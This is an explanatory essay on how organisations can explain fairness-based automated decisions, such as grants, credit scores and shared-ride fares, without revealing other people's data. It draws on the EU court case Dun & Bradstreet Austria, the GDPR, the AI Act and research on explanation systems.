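# Explaining fairness-based automated decisions to the people affected without citing other people's cases

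## Why a fair decision about one person depends on other people

Automated decision systems are computer programs that grant or refuse things people apply for, such as loans, school places, job interviews or emergency aid. Organisations often build them around a fairness objective, which is a goal for the outcome across all applicants. The objective might be that the neediest applicants get help first, or that men and women get loans at the same rate. Someone who is refused (the affected person) will want a reason, and some legal systems give her a right to one. The most direct reason is often a comparative explanation, which cites what another identifiable person has, wanted, scored or received. But those facts are third-party data, meaning personal data about someone other than the person asking, and the organisation may have no right to share them.

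A comparison-free explanation uses only the rule, the affected person's own data and, at most, aggregate figures such as totals or averages. How much it can explain depends on how much other people affected the decision.

### Three letters about one refusal

Imagine a hardship fund with three grants and five applicants. A program scores each applicant's need out of 100, and the scores come out at 91, 84, 70, 62 and 40. The fund's rule is to relieve the greatest need first, so the grants go to the people with 91, 84 and 70. Ines, who scored 62, asks why she got nothing. The fund could write any of these:

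- "You scored 62. Tomas, who scored 70, received the last grant."
- "You scored 62. The lowest score that received a grant was 70."
- "The fund aims to share its money fairly, and we could not offer you a grant."

The letter that names Tomas lets Ines check that the rule puts him ahead of her. If she knows him, she can also object that his score looks wrong, which neither of the other letters allows. But she learns his score too, which shows how badly off he is. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) point out in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* that even the bare fact of receiving an anti-poverty benefit discloses poverty, and that such disclosure can provoke shame or jealousy among peers.

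If the fund tells Ines only that the lowest winning score was 70, she can compare it with her own 62, and if the fund publishes its scoring method, she can also recompute the 62. But she can't confirm that 70 was the lowest winning score, because the fund could have given a grant to somebody with 55 and sent her the same letter. So her verifiability (her ability to confirm, from what the fund tells her, that the decision follows the announced rule) is partial. She also learns that somebody scored exactly 70 and, if she knows who got the grants, that each of them scored at least 70.

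The letter about sharing money fairly gives Ines nothing to check, since the fund could send it to anyone, including a person it had refused by mistake. It also reveals almost nothing about the other applicants. But if she knows the rule and the number of grants, she can infer from the refusal alone that at least three people scored as high as she did.

### The line is somebody's score

The fund never chose the cut-off of 70, although that number looks like an aggregate figure, much like the cut-offs that some school systems publish. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), a study of advice to rejected applicants, explains that a system with *k* places to fill has no fixed threshold, so it ranks everyone and uses the *k*-th highest score as the cut-off. Here *k* is three, and Tomas has the third-highest score. If he had not applied, the cut-off would have dropped to 62, and Ines would have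 received a grant even though her income and debts were the same.

This complicates counterfactual explanations, the most popular kind of explanation that doesn't compare the person with others. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the person's own data for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. They define a counterfactual as the result of changing some of the person's variables while holding all the others constant, ideally with the smallest change that alters the decision. Ines would be told that a score above 70 would have won her a grant. That is true of the round just finished, provided everyone else's scores stay the same.

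It is unreliable as advice about the next round. Suppose Ines and the applicant who scored 40 both reapply with documents for expenses they had left out, both now score 72, and the other three reapply unchanged. The scores are 91, 84, 72, 72 and 70. Ines and the other applicant both followed the advice, but only one grant is left for the two of them, and Tomas, with 70, no longer gets one. In the model in Jabbari's *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026), a random draw settles ties at the cutoff, which would give each of the two an even chance. Jabbari's experiments show that advice holds up better when the system accounts in advance for how the cutoff will move, though tailoring a target to each person can make the advice harder to follow. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) also describes this problem as competition, because people following different recommendations under a capacity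 limit compete for the same scarce places.

Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) go further in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, a survey of how to explain decisions that combine several people's preferences. They write that a counterfactual can give a refused borrower hope of improving the odds next time, but that there is no equivalent in such settings. That is probably too strong for the hardship fund, since better paperwork can raise a score, although nobody would want to advise Ines to raise hers by becoming poorer.

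When two people apply for one grant, even a carefully worded explanation to one reveals information about the other. Suppose only Ines and Tomas apply, and the fund tells Ines that the grant went to the person in greater need. She then knows that Tomas scored at least 62. She would know this even if the fund deleted that sentence, because under the announced rule she would have received the grant if he had scored lower. Any true reason that connects her refusal to the rule carries the same information, and a letter that avoided it would be too vague to explain anything.

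### Absolute standards and lotteries

The fairness of a decision does not always depend on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on justice distinguishes comparative from non-comparative justice, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the difference with admission to a music school. The decision can be judged non-comparatively, by whether it respects the applicant's own ability to succeed on the violin programme, or comparatively, by setting it beside the decisions other applicants received.

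If the hardship fund promised a grant to everyone who scored 60 or more, it would refuse only the applicant with 40. "You scored 40 and the standard is 60" would fully explain that refusal without mentioning anyone else. But four applicants scored 60 or more, and the fund has only three grants. An absolute standard works when there is enough of the resource for everyone who meets it.

A lottery also needs no one else's data. The fund could write that five people applied, that it drew three names, and that hers was not among them. That wouldn't show the draw was honest, though holding it in public would help. But an equal lottery gives the applicant with 40 the same three-in-five chance as the applicant with 91, which poorly suits a fund meant to relieve need.

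Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, look for a rule between the equal lottery and greatest-need-first. They borrow the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which a person has when fairness requires that she get the good. Claims have to be compared between people, whereas a right settles what must happen without any comparison. The paper derives two conditions from this idea. Stronger claims should bring better chances, but they should not completely override weaker ones. The equal lottery fails the first condition, and greatest-need-first fails the second because it leaves Ines and the applicant with 40 no chance. The argument is stronger when the scores are uncertain predictions, since the eight-point difference between Tomas and Ines might then be mostly noise.

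Their remedy is a weighted lottery. In each draw, a person's chance is her claim divided by the sum of the claims still in the draw. The five scores add up to 347, so Ines would have a chance of 62/347 in the first draw, about 18 percent, against 26 percent for the applicant with 91. Checking her 18 percent again involves the other applicants, because Ines needs the total of all five scores. By subtracting her own score, she learns that the other four sum to 285. That is fairly harmless with five people, but if only she and Tomas were in the draw, the same subtraction would give her his exact score.

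### What a fairness objective compares

In some cases, the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out, we can work out what a person is due only by looking at what others get. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) cites this point and notes that virtually all fairness ideals for algorithms are comparative. Three of these ideals recur in the cases that follow.

**Envy-freeness** means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, contrasts it with threshold criteria such as fair-share guarantees, which promise each person a share worth at least a set value by that person's own valuations. He notes that neither kind of criterion can be met when there are two people and a single valuable item. In the hardship fund, Ines envies all three recipients, and any way of assigning three grants to five people who want one would leave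 someone envious. Envy does not always mean unfairness, though. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, imagine a careers fair where a student who gets no interview envies one with much higher grades who does. Because interview places are limited, they do not consider this unfair.

**Individual fairness** requires that people who are alike in relevant respects receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2012, made this precise. They assume a public measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people are for the task at hand, and a procedure *M* that assigns each person a set of chances over the possible outcomes. The procedure is fair if, for every pair,

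D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. Suppose the fund measures difference as the gap in scores divided by 100. Tomas and Ines are then 0.08 apart, so their chances of a grant may differ by eight percentage points at most. Greatest-need-first gives him certainty and her nothing, which breaks the condition badly. The rule that favours need as steeply as the condition permits would give the five applicants chances of roughly 82, 75, 61, 53 and 31 percent. Ines could read the public measure without seeing anyone's file, but her 53 percent depends on the average of all five scores.

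A **group fairness constraint** requires some rate, such as the acceptance rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Suppose the applicants with scores of 91, 84 and 70 live in town and the other two live in villages. Greatest-need-first accepts everyone from town and no one from the villages. To bring the acceptance rates closer, the fund could give two grants in town and one in the villages, making the rates 67 and 50 percent. Ines would then get a grant and Tomas, who scored higher, would not. His own score is not enough to explain the refusal. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) observe in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* that a person cannot detect such an adjustment, made after the scoring, unless the provider discloses it.

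### A limit on what a published figure gives away

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, define it for a procedure *M* that adds some randomness to what it publishes. Take any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

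Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

Epsilon (ε) is a policy choice. At zero, one person's record does not affect what anyone sees, and as ε grows the protection fades to nothing. One person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. For small values this factor is close to 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.1 a result can become only about 10 percent more likely. At ε = 1.1 the factor is about three, so someone who put the odds that Tomas had applied at 1 to 9 (a 10 percent chance) could raise them to at most 3 to 9 (25 percent). *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that explaining the protection with odds worked better for ordinary users than other methods, and that a value of ε alone means nothing to them. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) recommends a similar interpretation, and *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms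 of Disclosure Risk* (2025) recommends one based on how far an adversary's beliefs can shift.

The fund's exact line fails this test for every ε. The fund publishes 70 with Tomas in the data and 62 without him, so removing him takes the probability of "70" from one to zero, and zero times any multiplier is still zero. A list of recipients fails too, because whether Tomas is on it has to depend on his need. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore use a weaker condition, joint differential privacy. Their program computes a cut-off with random noise in it and privately sends each applicant a result showing which side they fall on. One person's data can decide that person's own result but can only slightly affect what everyone else receives. The loss from the noise becomes negligible in large populations.

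This dependence is not negligible when there are only a few applicants. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) proves that even the joint version of the privacy limit rules out usefully accurate allocation unless there are several copies of each good. If Ines and Tomas compete for one grant, his score can change her result from a certain yes to a certain no, so the decision breaks the limit before the fund explains it.

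### Understanding, checking and contesting

An explanation can help a person understand a decision, check it or contest it, and it can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. To understand the refusal, Ines needs to know which rule and which facts produced it, and the line at 70 is enough for that. To check it, she needs to confirm that the fund followed its own rule, and the line only partly helps her do that.

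In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Wachter and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions, but Huang and Grote are more pessimistic because counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Suppose the fund recorded Ines's rent as 400 a month when she pays 900, and her true score is 74. Learning that a score above 70 would have won does not show her that the rent is wrong. She could find the error in a copy of the figures the fund holds on her, which are her own data.

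Huang and Grote also suggest letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" changes on the model. Ines could enter the correct rent and see the answer change. But when people compete for places, she could also work out Tomas's score in about six answers by trying higher and lower values. A loan with a fixed threshold would not have this privacy problem.

The mistake may also be in Tomas's file. If he should have scored 55, Ines should have ranked third and received the grant. She cannot learn this from an explanation that leaves out comparisons with other people. She would need a court, a regulator or an auditor who could look at both files.

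## A credit refusal in Vienna and the right to check the explanation

EU law has a procedure for someone like Ines, who cannot tell whether a refusal was right without seeing another person's file. It comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which began with a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice of the EU decided what a company must tell a person its software has scored, and what it must do when the full answer would include third-party data.

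The score in this case was a forecast of whether one customer would pay. It had no fairness objective, and she was not competing with anyone for the contract. The case matters here because it sets the law on third-party data in explanations, and that law also applies to automated decisions that aim at a fair outcome across people.

### Very good credit and no contract

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from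 telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

Although the ruling was final, the agency gave CK no more information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined, saying the agency had already disclosed enough. CK appealed to the city's administrative court, which referred the case to Luxembourg. In its referral order, the court found the agency's account very probably untrue, because it described CK's credit standing as very good, yet the operator had relied on the same agency when it refused her a contract for 10 euros a month (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

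CK bases her claim on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. In both of these situations, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(3) entitles her to a copy of her data, but under Article 15(4) that right must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others.

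In December 2023, the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a German case, that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. This ruled out an objection the agency might have raised, that it had only calculated a score and the operator had made the decision. CK's case had been on hold until that judgment. The Vienna court then kept its own questions before the Court because *SCHUFA* had not answered them.

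### What it would take to check a score

To enforce the 2019 ruling, the Vienna court had to spell out exactly what the agency owed CK, and it appointed a university professor as its expert. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all count alike.

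The expert also wanted the agency to show, for each factor, where the neighbouring interval begins and what its value is. This is close to a counterfactual explanation because CK could see how far her data were from a better value.

With this information she could recalculate her score. The expert required the formula to produce her actual score, and that score had to make the conclusion about her plausible. A "very good" rating followed by a refusal would not meet the second requirement. But a matching result would not prove that the agency had used the formula it disclosed.

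Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agency gives each person a value out of 100 for age, for address and for payment history. It tells CK that her values are 90, 60 and 30 and that her score is their plain average, 60. The arithmetic is correct, but she would also score 60 under a formula that used only her address, or one that gave address 80 percent of the weight and the other two factors 10 percent each. She can't tell from her own file which formula the agency used. She could tell from the file of someone with the values 90, 30 and 30, who would score 50 under the plain average and 30 under the address-only formula.

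The expert therefore asked for a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien reproduced the details in its order. The list had to contain at least 100 people. The agency had to document each case as fully as CK's, or let the court choose a smaller number, at least 25, to document that fully. The agency would have to justify every score that departed from the disclosed formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the computer systems.

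How much such a sample proves depends on its size and on who picks it. If the disclosed formula is wrong for one person in ten and the court picks 25 cases at random, the formula still has about a 7 percent chance of fitting all of them. With 100 cases, the chance is below one in 30,000. An agency could also invent cases that fit the formula, so the expert wanted it to state who had ordered each score, when it had supplied the score and to whom. Somebody could then ask those customers whether the records were real.

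This check would be thorough, but it would show CK the birth dates, addresses and credit scores of at least 25 strangers. Removing their names would hardly help if the addresses remained. The Vienna court asked whether the agency could show these data only to an authority or a court, an arrangement it called a "black box", and whether CK should at least receive a pseudonymised version.

### An explanation she can understand

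The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives CK a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result (paragraph 58), in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A plausible account of some other calculation would not comply, because it would not describe what was actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used, and the agency cannot leave this out because the system is complex.

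In paragraph 59 the Court ruled that an agency can't meet its duty by merely sending the customer a complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible.

This makes sense if the aim is for CK to understand the decision. It works less well if she wants to check it, because only the formula would let her, or a friend good at mathematics, recompute the score. The expert had put it on the minimum list for that reason. The Court did not forbid the Vienna court from ordering the formula in addition to a plain explanation, and the word "mere" seems to leave room for that. But nothing in the judgment clearly entitles CK to the formula.

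The Court then offered an alternative (paragraph 62). The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the agency told CK to what extent a variation in the personal data it took into account would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, of the kind that Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind. It suits a credit score better than it suited the hardship fund, because CK's result does not shift when other people improve their applications. (US law takes a different approach and has lenders state their main reasons for refusing credit.)

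CK would still have to trust the agency if it gave her a counterfactual. She couldn't realistically move house to test a claim that she would have got the contract at a different address, and she can't change her date of birth at all. An agency that gave a false account of its formula could also give a false counterfactual to match.

### Other people's data go to an authority or a court

On third-party data, the Court started from the principle that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights. Other people's privacy can limit what CK receives, but must not result in her receiving nothing. The Court took its method from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21), a 2023 judgment about a staff register in a Swedish lawsuit. In that case, it accepted that a national court may examine third parties' personal data itself to weigh the interests, and may then disclose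 all or part of the data to the other side if that goes no further than necessary.

The same applies to explanations of automated decisions (paragraph 74). If a company believes that the information it owes contains protected third-party data or trade secrets, it must give that information to the competent data protection authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, which limits the harm to the third parties.

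In paragraph 75 the Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. A member state can't decide the outcome in advance when EU law requires case-by-case balancing. That reasoning should count equally against a national rule that always kept third-party data out of explanations, although the Court did not have such a rule before it.

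If the hardship fund's refusals are fully automated and serious enough to come under Article 22, a letter giving Ines only her own score would be incomplete. The procedure "actually applied" to her includes the ranking against other applicants, and it should also include any adjustment between town and villages that the fund made after scoring. If the fund thought it could not reveal the cutoff of 70 because that number is Tomas's score, it would have to put the matter before an authority or court. An official could then read both files and might notice that Tomas should have scored 55.

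The judgment does not require the official to look for such a mistake. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should independently verify that the third parties' data are correct. The Court answered that the authority or court must balance the interests *in order to determine the extent of access*, which is a narrower task. An official could do it properly by reading the list of scores and deciding that CK may not see it, without running any of the scores through the formula. Data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need for their work, and the Vienna court already had an expert with a testing plan, but the judgment does not oblige anyone to carry out that plan.

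### What CK can verify for herself

She can check her inputs, because the right of access covers the personal data the agency holds on her. She can also ask for the credit profile the agency produced for the operator. The Court addressed this because the agency may never have shown CK the profile that led to the refusal, which could explain the discrepancy (paragraph 64). If the two results differ, the agency has to explain how it reached the "actual" one (paragraph 65). This may be the most useful part of the judgment for her, since she can compare the two results without a formula or anyone else's data.

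CK cannot confirm that the procedure in the explanation is the one the agency ran. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can establish that it matches the facts. The Court of Justice did not answer this directly. It rephrased the question as one about how exhaustive the explanation must be, and in paragraph 63 it dealt with the accuracy of CK's personal data, not the accuracy of the agency's account of its method. A false account would break the law, but CK would struggle to detect one that was consistent with her own file.

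She can therefore check only part of the explanation herself, and depends on an authority or a court for the rest. That arrangement is acceptable if the institution has time and technical help. But more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the Luxembourg judgment, and few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long. A cryptographic proof would be another way to check that the agency had applied its announced rule, and no judge would have to read anyone's file.

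### Austria after the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court therefore had to decide what the agency must hand over. That court does not appear to have published a decision in CK's case since then, and it is not publicly known whether she ever received the formula or any part of the list.

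Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), which had ruled for CK in 2019, had suspended at least one other data protection complaint until the EU Court of Justice decided CK's case.

Within two weeks of the judgment, in a notice of 11 March 2025, the data protection authority told the trade association for financial service providers that it would apply the judgment immediately and that breaches could lead to fines (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority expects a high standard, and a general description of how credit scoring works will probably not be enough, because the explanation must address the individual's own case. The notice repeats the Court's passage on third-party data, but its practical instructions are about trade secrets, which a company must make available to the authority if it wants to rely on them. It does not describe how the authority would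 test an explanation against other people's scores.

Later that year the authority decided a complaint against another credit agency, KSV1870, and an energy supplier. It barred automated decisions based on the complainant's score without consent and ordered full information within four weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In principle this route is much quicker than CK's, although in 2019 CK also had an order requiring that she be informed.

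### The AI Act and the plans to amend the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help. CK would have sent her request to the phone operator, which used the score, and not to the agency.

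However, the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide such a right, and it has no procedure for third-party data like the one in CK's case. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But a simple formula with fixed weights might not qualify as an AI system.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the Act's original timetable, it began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed part of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not seem to affect it. But the postponed sections include the provision that classifies Annex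 III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. As of December 2026, a refused applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Omnibus, which would have reworded Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take automated decisions. A company could have called an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal left the text of Article 15 alone, but a change to Article 12 would have let companies refuse or charge for access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect anyone who wants an explanation mainly to fight a refusal. *Workplace Data Abuses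 Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

The member states have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl's report on that position, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), concentrates on cookies, pseudonymised data and AI training, so it is less certain how the agreed position treats automated decisions. The European Parliament expects to have its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.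 Until a new law takes effect, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court interpreted them in CK's case.

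## Shared taxis, timetables and priority seats: choosing what to reveal

Unlike the program that scored CK's credit, some programs have to balance people's conflicting wishes, for instance when they decide in what order a shared taxi drops off its passengers or which teacher gets the classroom in the morning. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) proposed treating the explanation of such decisions as a separate research problem. They argue that ordinary explanations of a program's output assume the user knows the program's goal. When several people are involved, the user often doesn't, because the goal depends on what the others want. They say an explanation should aim for user satisfaction and has to take fairness, envy and privacy into account.

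They suggest that a program should first produce a set of possible explanations and then use a model of people's reactions to pick the best one for this user. When it picks an explanation, the program also has to choose which of the other people's preferences to disclose.

### Why the taxi drops Alice first

In Kraus and colleagues' main example, an app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may annoy him. The researchers list several things the app could tell Bob. The table sorts them by what they disclose about Alice and whether they answer his question.

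| What the app could tell Bob | What it discloses about Alice | Does it explain the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing saves you $10 | Nothing | No |
| Very few taxis are available at 8 am | Nothing | No |
| Her stop is on your route and adds 5 minutes to your trip | Roughly where she is going | Partly |
| Dropping you first would add 15 minutes to her trip | Her travel time | Yes, together with the 5 minutes |
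| She is paying $30 | Her fare | Only if a higher fare buys an earlier stop |
| She teaches at 8 am and would be late | Her job and working hours | Yes |

Telling Bob about the $10 saving and the taxi shortage involves no comparison with Alice, but it only explains why he is sharing a taxi. He could save the same $10 if the taxi dropped him first. To explain the drop-off order, the app has to refer to Alice's journey in some way.

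The two travel times seem to do this best. Bob loses 5 minutes, Alice would have lost 15, and he can check both figures on a map. He also learns little from them beyond what he would see from the back seat when she gets out. The 8 am class may be more persuasive, but it reveals to a stranger where and when Alice works, and Bob can't check it.

If the app's rule is to add as little travel time as possible, it could even leave out the 15 minutes and tell Bob only the rule and his own 5 added minutes. He could then infer that the other order would have added at least 5 minutes to Alice's trip, much as Ines could infer that Tomas scored at least 62.

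In the paper's other example, two teachers, also called Bob and Alice, share a classroom and each need it for four hours. Bob can teach between 9 and 4 and prefers 10 to 3. Alice can teach between 8 and 2 and prefers 10 to 2. The program gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, so both teach partly outside their preferred hours. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the program should tell Bob that he is teaching from 3 to 4 because Alice can't, and whether it matters if the two are friends or have never met.

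Withholding an explanation from Bob would do very little to protect Alice's privacy in this case. If the classroom opens at 8 and Bob had only hours he likes, Alice would have to teach at 3 or later. So if he trusts the program not to give him a bad hour needlessly, he can work out that a late hour would be worse for her, or impossible. He can't work out the reason, which might be a child to collect or a medical appointment, and the program doesn't need to reveal it. In a timetable for fifty teachers, he probably couldn't even tell whose constraint had led to his bad hour.

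### A desk on Thursday

Kraus later worked on EXPRES, a system that explains why requests in work schedules were refused. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and tests it on the return to the office at the bank J.P. Morgan, which had fewer desks than employees.

The bank ranks requests by kind: first a minimum number of office days, then a day with an important meeting, then a day with one's working group, and last a preferred weekday. In the worked example, an employee called Edith would like to come in on Thursday, but the schedule gives all five desks to other people. For each desk, EXPRES looks for the highest-ranking satisfied request that concerns the person at that desk and ranks at least as high as Edith's. It then removes the names and counts the requests of each kind. Edith learns that three desks went to people who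 needed their minimum number of days, one to somebody with a meeting, and one to somebody who had to be in with a working group.

There are usually many such explanations, so EXPRES can choose which one to give. In simulations with ten employees, a refused weekday had 44.5 on average. If Alice's meeting is confidential, EXPRES can instead cite her working group request, which the schedule also satisfied.

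But the meeting ranks higher and may be why Alice got the desk. When the program swaps one true statement for another to protect Alice, Edith can't be sure she has the real reason. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied" in CK's case. A desk on Thursday is hardly important enough for that law to cover, but a similar swap could matter more in a roster that decides how many paid shifts someone gets.

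The researchers also showed 28 employees six explanations of Edith's refusal and asked them to choose the three most satisfying. Three came from EXPRES and three from managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool. The explanation that EXPRES ranks highest was the most popular, chosen by 22 employees. But 17 chose a human's remark that too many team members had requested Thursday, which made it more popular than one of the three from EXPRES.

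That remark doesn't fit the schedule well. George and Charlie, who got two of the five desks, had not asked for Thursday in particular. They wanted at least four office days and were away for one day that week, so they needed every other day. Han and Daphne had asked for Thursday and, like Edith, didn't get it. The 28 employees could not have noticed this, because the researchers showed them only Edith's requests and schedule.

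### Telling passengers what pleases them

In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) explicitly aimed to make passengers more satisfied with a shared ride they had already chosen, so that they would use the service more. They call this a form of persuasive technology, and say that their explanations do not try to explain the system's output.

Sixteen of the seventeen explanations compare the shared ride with a private taxi or public transport. They give the difference in time or cost, as an amount or a percentage, and from the point of view of either ride. The seventeenth reports how much carbon dioxide the passenger saved by not riding alone. None of them mentions another rider, but only because they avoid the question of how the program treated this passenger relative to the others.

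Zar and colleagues first prove that an app trying to make a private taxi seem expensive has to disclose every price except perhaps the lowest, provided that the app can't lie and the passenger is rational. Suppose the taxi would have cost $10, $15 or $20, each equally likely, and the app can either state the true price or say nothing. If it stated only the $20 price, a passenger who heard nothing would guess $12.50, the average of the other two. Stating a true price of $15 would therefore make the taxi seem more expensive than saying nothing. But if the app states both $15 and $20, a passenger who hears nothing can infer that the price was $10.

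*Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023) extends the analysis to apps that can lie. If lying gains the app nothing, it must still disclose everything. If the app is only penalized for lying, there are two kinds of stable outcome. Either the app is truthful but sometimes has to keep silent, or it gives false information.

An organisation that withholds a comparison to protect other people's privacy can also look as though it has something to hide. A fixed rule against disclosing such comparisons would help, because the organisation would then withhold them whether or not they were flattering.

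Real passengers may not reason so far ahead, so Zar and colleagues also built a program, AXIS, that selects explanations. They trained and tested it in four experiments with 953 online workers in the United States:

- 343 people played representatives of a ride service and chose, from all 17 kinds, the explanations they thought would please a customer. The researchers kept six kinds.
- 180 people chose among those six for a range of rides. Their choices trained a small neural network, which could then predict whether people would choose a given explanation about 75 percent of the time.
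- 156 people rated their satisfaction with imagined rides from 1 to 7. They saw either AXIS's selection or the full times and prices of the alternatives.
- 274 people did the same with either AXIS's selection or a random one.

AXIS's selections earned higher satisfaction than full disclosure (p < 0.00001) and than random selections (p < 0.001), although the rides themselves were identical.

One of the rides took 13 minutes and cost $7.53. With full disclosure, the passenger learned that a private taxi would have taken 12 minutes and cost $13.83, and that public transport would have taken 26 minutes and cost $2.50. The explanation AXIS generated said instead that she had saved $6.30 over a taxi, that a taxi would have cost 83 percent more, and that she had saved 4 minutes over public transport. The first two statements express the same price difference. The 4 minutes appears to be an error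 in the paper, since 26 minus 13 is 13. The explanation also omitted that public transport would have cost a third of what she paid.

None of these messages explains why she paid $7.53. The researchers had split each taxi's total fare in proportion to what each passenger would have paid alone. Her $7.53 is 54 percent of her private fare of $13.83, so everyone in her taxi paid 54 percent of their own private fare. The app could have told her this using only the rule, her own fare and one aggregate figure, and it would have given her a reason to think the split was fair. She could have checked her own part with a fare calculator, but she couldn't have confirmed that the others paid the same rate. The explanation would not be perfectly private, because anyone who sees where a fellow passenger gets out could look up the private fare for that trip and work out what the passenger paid.

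*Generation Y’s Information Needs Concerning Sharing Rides in Autonomous Mobility on Demand* describes a choice experiment in which 154 people considered sharing rides with strangers and were sometimes shown the stranger's name, picture or rating. Overall, they wanted about 25 percent off the price of an unshared ride. These personal details are meant to make the stranger more acceptable and wouldn't explain a fare or a route.

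### Splitting money by agreed principles

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing money that people earn together. It pays each person the average of what she adds to the group's earnings, taken over every order in which the members could join. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon (2022), in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, build explanations from the four principles, or axioms, that only this rule satisfies together:

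- The shares add up to the total.
- People who contribute identically get the same.
- A person who contributes nothing gets nothing.
- If a situation is the sum of several smaller ones, each person's share is the sum of her shares in those.

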